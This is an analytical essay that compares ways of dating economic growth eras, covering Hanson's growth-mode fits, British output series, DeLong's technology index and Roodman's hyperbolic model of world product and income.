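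| Model | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Date it becomes the largest component | Doublings of world product it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE (start of series) | 8.7 |
| Sum of exponentials | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Sum of exponentials | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Sum of exponentials | Industry | 15 | 1903 | more than 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE (start of series) | 8.9 |
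| CES | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The sum and the CES version each have eight adjustable numbers, and their average errors are 1.8% and 1.7%. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10%, but it has far fewer adjustable numbers, and it reaches infinity in 2004. The small errors are weak evidence for the two models. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman remarks that if a model consists only of a curve plus an unspecified error, then every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline. Testing a model therefore requires specifying how its errors behave. The errors in Hanson's fits do not look like independent noise, since the main ones are swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

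### One series, three dates for industry

The farming dates in the two models are only about 150 years apart. For industry, the same data give 1730, 1903 or 2020, depending on the model and on whether the unnamed component counts as part of the industrial era.

Gross world product gives no obvious date for the beginning of industry, partly because growth sped up gradually. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 1, using DeLong's figures without the quality adjustment. The doublings took about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

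A sum of two exponentials cannot accelerate that slowly. If farming doubles every 860 years and industry every 15, growth goes from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the two rates in about a century. To match an acceleration that lasted much longer, the sum needs an intermediate component, which takes over in 1730. All of DeLong's income figures for the eighteenth century come from his population rule, so an upturn around 1730 is an upturn in population and has little to do with factories. The potatoes and maize that Garfinkel discusses could have caused much of it.

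The CES model instead spreads one transition over the whole period. By its parameters, growth was a tenth of the way from the farming rate to the industrial rate in about 1806 and will be nine-tenths of the way there in about 2234. The midpoint is 2020, when the components are equal and the economy grows at about half its eventual rate. Finney objected that an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years seemed too fast and that 15 to 20 years would be more reasonable. Hanson replied that the economy was still in the middle of the transition, so the model implied the 15-year doubling time of the previous half-century. The 2020 dominance date therefore depends on a final growth rate that the world has never reached.

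Finney also asked whether agriculture could still be producing more than industry in 2000. It could not if the two terms are taken literally, and Hanson concedes in his May text that much of the economy outside farming would have to belong to the "old" mode. He speculates that the new mode may be scientific communication among specialists rather than factories, and advises looking for activities that were already growing at the new rate before the transition. The components in the sum are also hard to take literally. Roodman points out that adding up exponentials implies that the beginnings of every later revolution were already growing among our ape-like ancestors. If industry had doubled every 15 years until 1903, it would have been too small to feed one person in about 1400.

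The dates also vary because a world total combines countries that industrialised at different times. Suppose ten economies of equal size each jump overnight from 0.1% growth to 3%. The first jump raises world growth only to 0.4%. If the other economies follow over two centuries, world growth rises gradually throughout that time, even though the change in each country was sudden. A curve fitted to the total will then show a gradual transition with a late midpoint, and that date will reflect how industry spread rather than when it began.

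Uneven spread can't be the whole explanation. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, while Crafts and Mills found that British output grew by about 2% a year after 1781. If the CES model's final rate were the growth rate of an industrial country, Britain should have grown several times faster than it did. Growth in Britain, the first country to industrialise, also sped up gradually, so dating each country separately would make the industrial boundary sharper but still not abrupt.

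### Testing the fits

Hanson checked his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for 2000. World product rose 37-fold in that century. The sum model predicted a 35-fold rise and the CES model only a 22-fold one. The CES model fell short mainly because, without the last century of data, it put the dominance of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years rather than 6.3. Hanson still preferred the CES model, but he concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to date eras.

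The sum's success is less impressive than it looks. Output rose 37-fold in DeLong's quality-adjusted series, but about 19-fold without the adjustment. DeLong applied the same yearly adjustment to the nineteenth century as to the twentieth, so the data up to 1900 already contained a trend that he assumed would continue. Hanson had also seen the whole series when he chose four components.

The years since 2000 offer a better test, because neither Hanson nor DeLong had data for them. GWP only doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Hanson's parameters imply about a 2.4-fold increase under the sum and a 2.7-fold increase under the CES model. Part of the gap arises because the doubling leaves out DeLong's quality adjustment. Extending that adjustment to 2019 would raise the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, which is close to the sum but well short of the CES model, in which growth keeps rising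 towards 11.6% a year.

### The next mode

Hanson then asked what would happen if another transition resembled the earlier ones. In the CES model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. He also noted that the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as maximum brain size among animals, which had doubled roughly every 34 million years before humans appeared. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively. In his illustration, the new mode first affects growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

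Three similar ratios are not much evidence for the remarkable precision that Hanson attributes to the estimate. One of them compares brain size with economic output, and another depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed. The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range for the next doubling time, from about 18 days to four years, and even that range depends partly on speed-ups to and from the unnamed component. Without that component, industry, with a doubling time of 15 years, grows about 57 times as fast as farming. Another speed-up of that size would make output double every three months.

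The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode added only as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the CES model would put its end in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson suggests that faster modes did not appear sooner because each may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, output would be worth tracking because it would help determine when a transition becomes possible. But the explanation does not specify the size required for the next one.

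Hanson replaced the May text with a substantially newer version in October 2000, and later versions of the paper describe the projection differently. The May abstract gives the next doubling time in weeks, while the abstract now circulating with the paper gives it as "days, not years" and says the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode. The passage Karnofsky quotes has "roughly two weeks or less" and says the world economy "could" see the change, where the May text has "will likely". The change from weeks to days need not reflect a new estimate, because 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days. The current abstract's other figures also match the May tables, with each mode a hundred times faster than the last and multiplying output a few hundredfold.

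Hanson's later summaries kept the general idea but varied the numbers. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) still described the world as slowly approaching a true industrial doubling time of about six years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that within about a century the economy will switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the change will take five years or less.

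## Output per person

Output per person comes closest to measuring how well people live. Population and gross world product speed up with the arrival of farming and again with industry, while output per person tends to show one great transition, with industry. Even in DeLong's series, nearly all the growth in output before 1800 comes from population growth. Farming let the same land feed many more people, but under Malthusian conditions the added people consumed the extra food.

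### "Nothing happened" before 1800

Some economists go further and hold that incomes did not change in any important way before 1800. *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (Morris 2022) collects several versions of this view. The economist Robert Lucas put incomes in all traditional farming societies at the equivalent of $400 to $800 a year. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that the average person in 1800 was "no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC".

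Morris, an ancient historian, disagrees and complains that Clark made up the graph that illustrates the claim. Morris estimates that average incomes rose by less than 50% between 1000 BCE and 175 CE, then lost part of the gain by 1350. Skeletons suggest that people ate no better in 1500 CE than in 4000 BCE, but excavated houses suggest that they owned about three times as many manufactured goods in 1500 CE. Malthus himself had distinguished food from manufactured goods, because it is harder to increase the supply of food to meet demand than the supply of goods such as pots.

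Both sides can be roughly right. If three-quarters of spending goes on food and stays constant while the other quarter triples, total consumption rises by half. Over 5,500 years, that is less than 0.01% a year. Even a 50% rise between 1000 BCE and 175 CE would be only 0.035% a year, a doubling time of about 2,000 years. The change was real but too slow and too easily reversed to count as a growth mode in this series.

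Some societies did much better for a while. *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone 2021) calls these episodes efflorescences. Its examples include classical Athens, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Song China and Golden Age Holland. In Holland, output per person rose by about 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, while the population rose by 37%. That is growth in output per person of 0.9% a year, fast enough to double it in under 80 years. But the growth stopped, and in 1800 to 1807 output per person was only 4% higher than in the 1590s. Someone dating eras in Holland in 1590 could reasonably have mistaken the episode for a new growth mode.

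Goldstone suggests that pre-industrial incomes had a ceiling of roughly $1,800 a year in 1990 dollars, well above the top of Lucas's range. Several societies came near it, and none went far beyond it.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that England's population responded slowly to income, which helps explain how a golden age could last for generations without becoming permanent. In one version of their model, steady productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages, and 6% a decade quadruples them. If productivity then stops growing, wages fall back so slowly that half the fall takes 116 years in that version, and 354 years in another that holds days worked per person constant.

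### Six centuries of British output

Britain is a good place to test for breaks because it has annual estimates of output from 1270. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains how he and his co-authors built them from records of production. For crops, they multiplied the area sown by the yield, using manor accounts up to 1492, inventories of farmers' estates from 1553 to 1720 and farm accounts after that. For industry, they used sources such as export records for woollen cloth and a reconstructed record of every blast furnace.

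No farm records cover 1492 to 1553, so the team estimated food output from prices and wages. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population, which rules out any growth per person in either.

Crafts and Mills fitted their trends to these estimates, extended to 1913. The peak rates come from a version in which the trend can curve after 1781.

| Series | Period | Trend growth (% a year) | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
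|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | before 1663 | 0.03 | 2,300 |
| Output per person | 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 83 |
| Output per person | 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 257 |
| Output per person | after 1822 | 1.03 | 67 |
| Total output | 1476–1781 | 0.60 | 116 |
| Total output | after 1781 | 2.04 | 34 |
| Total output | peak, in 1857 | 2.27 | 31 |
| Industrial production | 1446–1781 | 0.67 | 103 |
| Industrial production | after 1781 | 2.66 | 26 |
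| Industrial production | peak, in 1842 | 2.99 | 23 |

Industrial production and total output both have a hump in the nineteenth century, and the curved trend fits them better than a straight one. Output per person has no such hump, and after 1822 a straight line fits it as well as the curved one. Growth in industrial production was therefore already slowing in the 1840s, and growth in total output from the late 1850s, while output per person kept growing at its new pace until the data end.

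Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, and their narrow margins of error assume that those dates are right. Before 1663, output per person grew by between zero and 0.06% a year (the 95% range), so it would have taken at least about 1,200 years to double. When they used a smoothing method that needs no break dates, the margins became so wide that trend growth was never clearly above zero, even after the industrial revolution. The precision therefore comes largely from assuming straight-line trends between breaks. They regard the smoothing result as misleading, and it would be odd to conclude from it that Victorian growth might have been due to chance. The switch from English to British data in 1700 is also uncomfortably close to the break at 1707.

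Averages over long periods hide most of this pattern. Output per person grew by about 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1770, a doubling time of 350 years, but most of the gain came in two spurts. The Black Death raised output per person by 36% without changing its trend, and the second spurt came after the Civil War. Goldstone calculates that output per person rose by 135% between 1270 and 1750, but would have risen by only 12% without the half-centuries 1350–1400 and 1650–1700.

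Population fell in both of those half-centuries, so Goldstone denies that either was the start of modern growth. He finds that if population had kept growing by 0.6% a year after 1650, the same total output would have left almost no gain per person. That goes too far, because the additional people would also have worked and raised output. But his more general point is sound. The economist Simon Kuznets required modern growth to combine rising population with rising output per person, and a break in output per person alone doesn't show that population was also rising.

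### Separating productivity from plague

Output per person can rise without better techniques, as it did after the Black Death. Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) separate productivity from the effects of plague by comparing wages with population. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and real wages rose substantially. Over the next 150 years, population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If techniques had improved much in the meantime, wages would have been higher in 1630 than in 1300 for the same population.

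To measure later improvements in productivity, they needed to know how much a larger population lowers wages when productivity stays the same. They estimated this from the Black Death by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, and found that each 1% rise in population lowers wages by about 0.7%. At that rate, doubling the population should cut wages by 38%. If wages fell by only 20%, productivity must have risen by about 30%. Their full model also includes capital and the response of population to wages.

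They find no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The last two rates imply doubling times of about 350 and 140 years. "No growth" here means between −1% and 1% a decade, which is consistent with the very slow progress that Kremer's theory requires. The start date of 1600 is only the most likely one. In the simple version of the model, there is a 60% chance that growth began before 1640.

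Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the second break at 1810 in advance, so their method does not date the industrial revolution. It measures how much productivity growth sped up at that date, and the result depends on how they treat land. In the simple model, where land matters as much in 1860 as in 1300, growth jumps from 4% to 19% a decade, fast enough for productivity to double in under 40 years. England's population was rising fast after 1760, which should have pushed wages down hard, so only a large rise in productivity can explain why wages went up.

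The full model lets land become less important as coal and steam replace firewood, horses and muscle. The effect of land on output, estimated from data on rents and capital, roughly halved between 1760 and 1860. Population growth then lowers wages less, and much less productivity growth is needed to explain them. Whether the industrial revolution was a sharp break in productivity therefore depends partly on whether reduced dependence on land counts as productivity growth.

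Dating by wages alone would put the start of lasting growth much later. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages fell slightly although productivity was rising. In this model, rapid population growth is enough to explain the pause, which Friedrich Engels blamed on capitalists keeping the gains.

### Broadberry against Clark

Clark's estimates of English income give a very different history from Broadberry's. Clark added up what people earned from labour, land and capital instead of adding up production. In his series, incomes at the time of the industrial revolution were no higher than they had been four centuries earlier.

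Broadberry attributes the difference mainly to the length of the working year. Medieval records usually give a daily wage, and Clark assumed that the number of days worked never changed. A labourer who goes from 200 to 300 days a year at the same daily wage earns 50% more, but Clark's method shows no gain. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared daily wages with the pay of workers on annual contracts, and concluded that people worked fewer days after the Black Death but eventually far more than before it. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the size of this change is still controversial. They also found an error in Clark's 2010 productivity series that creates a false drop of over a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

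Broadberry has the stronger argument about annual income before 1700, but his series may be less suitable for dating a change in what people were able to do. If people work more days a year, output per person rises even though nobody produces more in a day. This could explain some of the early growth in Broadberry's figures.

His critics have a stronger case for the late eighteenth century. His team's figures show farm output per person rising by 5.5% between 1750 and 1800. Goldstone points out that Clark's estimates show it falling by 35%, and two other sets show it falling by about 25%. The team's figures also imply that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year in the 1800s, slightly more than the beef and pork that the average person in China ate in 2018. At least one of the rival estimates relies on a model of demand, so it may share some of the weaknesses of wage data. Separate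 evidence comes from the heights of soldiers and prisoners, which declined for people born towards 1800, as one would expect if food was getting scarcer.

Goldstone recalculated output per person assuming that farm output per person fell by 25%. This lowers growth between the 1750s and the 1800s from 0.39% to 0.20% a year and lengthens the doubling time from about 180 to 350 years. The recalculation weakens the case for an era of continuous growth from 1650, but it does not affect the acceleration after 1800, which both sides accept.

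### The leading country and the world average

British figures date the change in the first country to industrialise. A world average gives a later date, as gross world product does, because other countries industrialised later. Suppose a country with 2% of the world's people has twice the income per person of the rest, and its income per person starts growing by 1% a year while incomes elsewhere stay constant. The country produces about 4% of world output, so average world income grows by only 0.04% a year. A century later the country is 2.7 times as rich, but the world average is still growing by only 0.1% a year. With stable populations, the average cannot grow by 0.5% a year until countries growing at 1% produce half of the world's output.

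This took a long time. According to Broadberry, other countries began to grow faster than Britain around 1870. About half of American and German workers were still in agriculture then, compared with 22% in Britain. Later, countries catching up could grow much faster than the leader, as Germany and Japan did after the Second World War. World average output per person can therefore keep accelerating long after the leading country's growth has steadied. It can also fall while every country gets richer, if population grows fastest in the poorest ones.

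The leading country gives an earlier and sharper date, but researchers have to decide which country that is. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) uses Britain before 1890 and the United States afterwards, whereas Roodman fitted his curve to French income. Picking each period's leader with hindsight can also create an impression of progress. Goldstone finds that Britain and the Netherlands in 1750 were within 15% of the income that northern and central Italy had reached in about 1450, although the series looks like one continuous advance as the lead passed from Italy to Holland to Britain.

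World average output per person is the right series for tracking the spread of higher living standards, but output per person in the leading country is a better guide to when a new way of growing first appeared.

### Growth by equal additions

All these doubling times assume that growth within an era is a steady percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity doesn't grow that way. They study total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If A is its level, g a fixed percentage and b a fixed amount, the two possibilities after t years are

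equal percentages: A(t) = A(0) × (1 + g)^t

equal additions: A(t) = A(0) + b × t

If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. This was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled. At this pace, the next doubling takes 80 years and the one after that 160. On this account, the productivity slowdown that economists describe occurs because equal yearly additions are a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

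Jones and colleagues fitted both models to American data for 1947 to 1983 and forecast the years to 2019. The additive model came close, but the percentage model forecast too much growth. In a longer test on data from 1890 to 2022, the additive model's typical error in ten-year forecasts was about a third smaller. They gave the percentage model a 90% weight at the start, but with the evidence up to about 1980, nearly all the weight had shifted to the additive one. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries. The result for China, where productivity took off around 1980 after a long stagnation, was unclear.

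The blog The Roots of Progress points out that a single straight line doesn't fit productivity over several centuries, because productivity has grown much faster than that. Philippon handles this by letting the yearly addition jump once between 1650 and 1700, again around 1830 and again around 1930. He links these jumps to technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity. The additive model therefore still has eras, but each has its own yearly addition instead of its own doubling time.

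A straight line fits the earliest of these eras poorly. By Crafts and Mills's rates, British output per person rose by less than half as much each year after 1707 as it had between 1663 and 1707, so a single line from the late seventeenth century to 1830 misses a large slowdown.

Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022) raises a different objection, that the model fits productivity better than output, which until recently seemed to grow by a steady percentage in rich countries. Part of the answer is that higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest more, so output per hour rises faster than productivity. With the weight of 0.3 that Philippon gives to capital, a doubling of productivity eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold. Starting from 1947, output per hour would double in 25 years, then in about 41, then in 66. People would still get richer by a larger amount each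 year, but percentage growth would fall towards zero. This is the reverse of Roodman's curve for GWP, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Marginal Revolution also questions whether total factor productivity measures anything definite, since new ideas often arrive inside new machines and it is hard to say where investment ends and innovation begins. The choice of units is a related problem, because economists can equally well express technology as the number of extra workers it is worth. Switching between the two measures preserves steady percentage growth but turns a straight line into a curve. The finding that productivity grows by equal additions therefore depends on how it is measured, though it is apparently useful for forecasting.

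If the additive model is right, a growth mode has no steady doubling time, and rules based on percentages can miss a new era. Suppose the yearly addition to American productivity had doubled in 2022 and stayed at that level. Productivity growth would have risen from about 0.9% to 1.7% a year, roughly its rate in the mid-1960s, and then begun to decline again. A search for record growth rates would have missed the change.

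## Weighing population against income on the same data

When a society feeds more people at the same standard of living, GWP rises and output per person does not. Both are versions of one formula:

index = income per person × population^a

The exponent a sets how much population counts. If a is 0, the index is income per person, and if a is 1, it is GWP. If a is 1/2, it is DeLong's technology index, which is income per person times the square root of population. The index's growth rate is very nearly the growth rate of income per person plus a times the growth rate of population. No value of a gives population alone, because income per person always has an exponent of 1. But when income per person is constant, every version with a above 0 grows in proportion to population growth.

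The choice of a matters a good deal even for recent history. The Overshoot's *"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"* puts average income at 9 times its 1870 level and population at 6 times. On these figures, the index has risen 9-fold if a is 0, 22-fold if a is 1/2 and 54-fold if a is 1.

### DeLong's technology index

In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong wants to measure the world's stock of useful ideas about manipulating nature and organising people. He disputes the claim that nothing happened before 1800, arguing that human capability rose for thousands of years while population growth used up the gains.

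DeLong argues for using the square root of population because natural resources are scarce but people are productive. If the population doubles on the same land and income per person stays the same, technology must have improved, because the land now supports twice as many people. But the added people's labour accounts for some of the extra output, so technology has not doubled. The square root puts the improvement at 41%. He leaves capital out because he believes the world's capital stock has been worth about three years' output since shortly after the invention of agriculture.

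He does not claim to have derived the exponent. In his post, which is written as questions and answers, he is asked whether he would insist on the square root over any other power between 0 and 1, and replies "No. But do you have a better idea?" *Slouching Towards Utopia* (DeLong 2022), the slides for a talk on his book of the same name, already had "What alternatives?" beside the formula. Like the exponent, many of the incomes and populations used in the index are judgements.

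His growth rates give these doubling times:

| Period | Growth of the technology index (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000–48,000 BCE | 0.009 | 7,700 |
| 48,000–8000 BCE | 0.002 | 35,000 |
| 8000–3000 BCE | 0.005 | 14,000 |
| 3000–1000 BCE | 0.030 | 2,300 |
| 1000 BCE–150 CE | 0.060 | 1,200 |
| 150–800 | 0.007 | 9,900 |
| 800–1500 | 0.056 | 1,200 |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17 | 410 |
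| 1770–1870 | 0.33 | 210 |
| after 1870 | at least 2.1 | 33 |

The arrival of farming barely raises the technology index. Lecture notes that DeLong published in late 2022 contain a version of the underlying table, in which population doubles from 5 to 10 million between 8000 and 6000 BCE while income per person falls by 25%, from $1,200 to $900. Output rises by 50%, but the index rises by only about 6%. With an exponent on population below about 0.4, the index would fall. Its first marked acceleration after farming comes around 3000 BCE, with bronze and writing, well over a thousand years after farming becomes dominant in Hanson's fits to GWP.

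In the same table, income per person then stays at exactly $900 until 1000 CE. For those seven thousand years the index is a constant times the square root of population, so it grows half as fast as population. In *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong writes that technology grew by about 5% a century before 1500 and that population growth of 10% a century cancelled the benefit. The 5% follows from the 10%, a flat income and the choice of exponent, rather than from a separate measurement. Someone who doubts the population figures therefore can't use the index as evidence that technology advanced in the Bronze Age.

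The slump between 150 and 800 is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single farming mode. In the podcast interview *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress (Ep. 172)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), DeLong estimates that the population in 800 was three times what it had been when classical Greece began, but says he cannot convince himself that technology grew any faster between 800 and 1500 than in the classical age. This also counts against theories in which more people always mean faster progress. He thinks growth since 1500 owes more to better institutions, which arrived in fairly distinct steps.

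### The boundary at 1870

DeLong concludes that the great boundary in economic history is 1870. By his figures, the index rose by a larger factor in the 150 years after 1870 than in the nearly 8,000 years before it. His date is almost 50 years later than the last break Crafts and Mills find in British output per person, as expected, since his index is a world total.

The size of the break is less clear. In the text of *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong says growth jumped in 1870 from 0.45% a year to at least 2.1%, but his list of growth rates in the same post gives 0.33% for 1770 to 1870. The lower figure fits his levels for the index, which rises from 0.71 in 1770 to 1 in 1870, or 0.34% a year. The index would double in about 150 years at 0.45% a year and in about 210 years at 0.33%.

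The higher rate matches a passage from DeLong's book, quoted by the blog Offsetting Behaviour (2022), that gives a doubling time of about 150 years for 1770 to 1870 and 35 years afterwards. The lower rate matches the table in his lecture notes, which implies growth of 0.365% a year, or a doubling time of about 190 years. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, he says "almost half a percent" but then describes technology as doubling every 70 years, which would require 1% a year.

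The estimates in DeLong (2026), *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, make a bigger difference. He now has technology growing by 8% a century from 800 to 1600, 20% a century from 1600 to 1775, 80% a century from 1775 to 1875, and 2% a year since. At these rates, it doubles in about 900, 380, 120 and 35 years. Growth speeds up 3.2-fold in 1775 and 3.4-fold in 1875, so the later date hardly stands out. In the list with 0.33%, growth sped up more than sixfold in 1870 and only twofold in 1770. DeLong calls all these figures guesses, and the case for 1870 over the 1770s depends on which set one uses.

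DeLong also notes that his measure of income mostly covers necessities and simple conveniences. On that measure, people today are about 16 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors. Multiplying by a tenfold gain in the variety of goods and a fourfold gain in lifespan would raise the figure to 640, though he doubts that such a large number means much more than "very different". This adjustment would sharpen the boundary of the modern era, but the boundary's date would depend on when variety and lifespan improved.

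DeLong's "modes of production" are easy to confuse with growth modes. In *The False Calm Before Steam* he starts a new age each time the index roughly doubles. Before 1500 he starts one each time it rises by about 41%, because he thinks smaller changes mattered more to poor societies. This gives new ages in 1870, 1905, 1930, 1965 and 2000, with another due in 2035. The doubling time is about the same in all of them, so they belong to one growth mode. Any quantity growing at a steady rate would produce such ages at regular intervals.

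### What the exponent measures

Economic theory offers a way to choose a. The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, writes output as

Y = A^σ × L^β × T^(1−β)

where A is the stock of ideas, L is labour, T is land, σ is positive and β lies between 0 and 1. (He also includes a term for temporary shocks such as war and famine.) Dividing by L gives output per worker, and if land is fixed the equation rearranges to

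A^σ = output per worker × L^(1−β), times a constant

This is the weighting formula with a equal to 1−β. The corresponding exponent in Ashraf and Galor's model is α, and the value of one half used to illustrate their model gives DeLong's index exactly. If landowners charge what their land adds to output, 1−β is also the share of income that goes to land. Using the square root therefore means assuming that half of all income goes to land.

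That is a reasonable guess for a medieval farming economy, though perhaps a little low. Bouscasse and colleagues found that wages fell when England's population grew, and the size of the fall suggests an exponent nearer 0.7. They also estimate that land's effect on output roughly halved during industrialisation, and it is much smaller today. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc show that income from all natural resources, including cropland, oil and minerals, has been no more than about 8% of world income since 1970, with no upward trend.

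A fixed exponent of one half therefore gives population growth too much weight in the modern era. The best exponent for measuring technology would start at one half or more and fall towards 0 as economies industrialise. Such an index would behave rather like GWP in the distant past and rather like output per person now.

### The same periods at different weights

Roodman's paper has a single table of population, GWP per person and GWP from 1 million BCE to 2019, so we can vary the weight on population while keeping the data fixed. The growth rates below come from that table, with doubling times in years in brackets.

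| Period | Population alone | a = 0 (output per person) | a = 1/2 (technology index) | a = 1 (GWP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.037% (1,850) | 0.0015% (45,000) | 0.020% (3,400) | 0.039% (1,800) |
| 1–1500 | 0.064% (1,080) | 0.019% (3,600) | 0.051% (1,350) | 0.083% (830) |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16% (430) | 0.026% (2,700) | 0.11% (660) | 0.19% (370) |
| 1700–1820 | 0.46% (150) | 0.066% (1,050) | 0.29% (240) | 0.52% (130) |
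| 1820–1870 | 0.41% (170) | 0.43% (160) | 0.64% (110) | 0.84% (83) |
| 1870–2019 | 1.2% (58) | 1.6% (43) | 2.2% (31) | 2.8% (25) |

Applying the same threshold to every column shows how the boundary depends on the series. If the industrial era begins when a series doubles in less than 200 years, it begins in 1700–1820 for population and GWP, and in 1820–1870 for output per person and the technology index. If the threshold is 100 years, it begins in 1820–1870 for GWP and after 1870 for the other series. Giving population full weight makes the boundary one period earlier at either threshold.

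The largest speed-ups show a different pattern. Growth in output per person after the year 1 speeds up most in 1820, when it rises more than sixfold, while population growth slows. Growth in population, GWP and the technology index speeds up most in 1870, by a factor of about three to three and a half.

The apparent support for DeLong depends on treating everything since 1870 as one period. If the last row ends in 1950, the technology index grows by 1.5% a year from 1870 to 1950, and its speed-up in 1870 is only 2.4-fold. Its largest speed-up is then 2.8-fold, in 1700, which is also when GWP and population speed up most. After 1950 the index's growth rate doubles again, to about 3% a year. On these figures no single date stands out for the index, because its growth speeds up by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8 at every date in the table, including 1950. Output per person still has its largest modern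 break in 1820.

The falling share of land affects these estimates too. With an exponent of 0.08 after 1870, technology would have grown by 1.7% a year instead of 2.2%, doubling every 41 years instead of every 31. If the exponent was still one half between 1820 and 1870, the speed-up in 1870 is 2.7-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

None of this helps much with farming, because the early income figures depend on the population figures. Roodman interpolates between an assumed $400 in 10,000 BCE and Maddison's $467 for the year 1 by raising income about 2.9% with every doubling of population. The growth rates in all four columns are therefore constant multiples of one another over this period, and any change of pace falls on the same date in all of them. We cannot tell from these data whether farming raised population before it raised income, or without raising income.

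The method also produces changes in trend that no source reports. Maddison's income figure falls slightly between 1 and 1000, so Roodman's interpolation has income falling as population rises. After 1000, interpolated income rises with population, growing 22% in two centuries, from $453 to $551. A researcher looking for breaks in output per person might well pick the year 1000, which is only the date of one of Maddison's estimates. The periods in the table above avoid the interpolated years by starting and ending at Maddison's dates, except at the beginning, where income is assumed to be $400. That assumption alone makes income growth appear to rise twelvefold in the year 1.

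### One model fitted to four series

Roodman also fitted the same model to GWP, population, GWP per person and French income per person. He dated the paper June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The data end in 2019, so the results don't reflect the pandemic or anything since.

The model adds two terms to the equation for hyperbolic growth:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

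Here Y is whichever series is under study, and B measures how strongly its growth rises with its size. The constant δ accounts for steady losses, as when machines wear out or people forget techniques. The model gives a range of likely values for each observation based on the one before it, and Roodman chose the parameters that make the recorded history most probable.

He preferred the data from 10,000 BCE, with one observation per decade after 1950. For each series he then calculated the median date at which the curve reaches infinity, which is the date by which it has done so in half of the model's possible futures. The column on doublings leaves out δ and the shocks.

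| Series | B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Median date of infinity, starting from 2019 | Median date of infinity, starting from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 | 68% | 2047 | 1527 |
| Population | 0.56 | 68% | 2175 | 1831 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 31% | 2028 | 6822 BCE |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 52% | 2065 | 6674 BCE |

GWP and population have almost the same B because for most of history GWP grew mainly through population. The dates of infinity differ by 128 years because population growth has slowed so much since the 1960s. The choice of series has a larger effect than most of Roodman's other choices. When he varied the starting date and the spacing of the GWP data, the median date ranged only from 2041 to 2073. Shifting all the early GWP figures down by their estimated margin of error moved it to 2050, and shifting them up moved it to 2043.

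The GWP date of 2047 still deserves little trust as a forecast, because the fitted equation overstates how fast the world economy was already growing. At the 2019 level of GWP, it implies growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. For population, the equation implies about 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1%.

The two fits to income per person are worse. Income was nearly level for thousands of years and then rose steeply, but the model can explain the change only by the level of income. World income per person was $400 at the start and $658 in 1700, so a modest rise in income must explain a very large rise in growth, and the estimate of B is high. Even with a high B, the fitted equation has income growing by about 0.017% a year at $400, roughly ten times the rate in the data for the period before the year 1. Typical simulated histories therefore take off within a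 few thousand years of 10,000 BCE, while real incomes stayed low until the nineteenth century. The equation also implies growth of nearly 8% in 2019, when GWP per person grew by 1.8%.

France has the same problem in a milder form. Roodman used it to represent the leading economies because good estimates reach back to 1280, drawn from research on wages and prices in records such as those for work on Chartres Cathedral. French income per person was $1,853 in 1400 and $1,867 in 1820, in 2011 dollars, and had risen to $3,086 by 1870. A rule that links growth only to income cannot explain why French income stagnated after 1400 but grew rapidly after 1820 from almost the same level. The French series also has only 21 observations, and its date of infinity has a margin of error of several decades.

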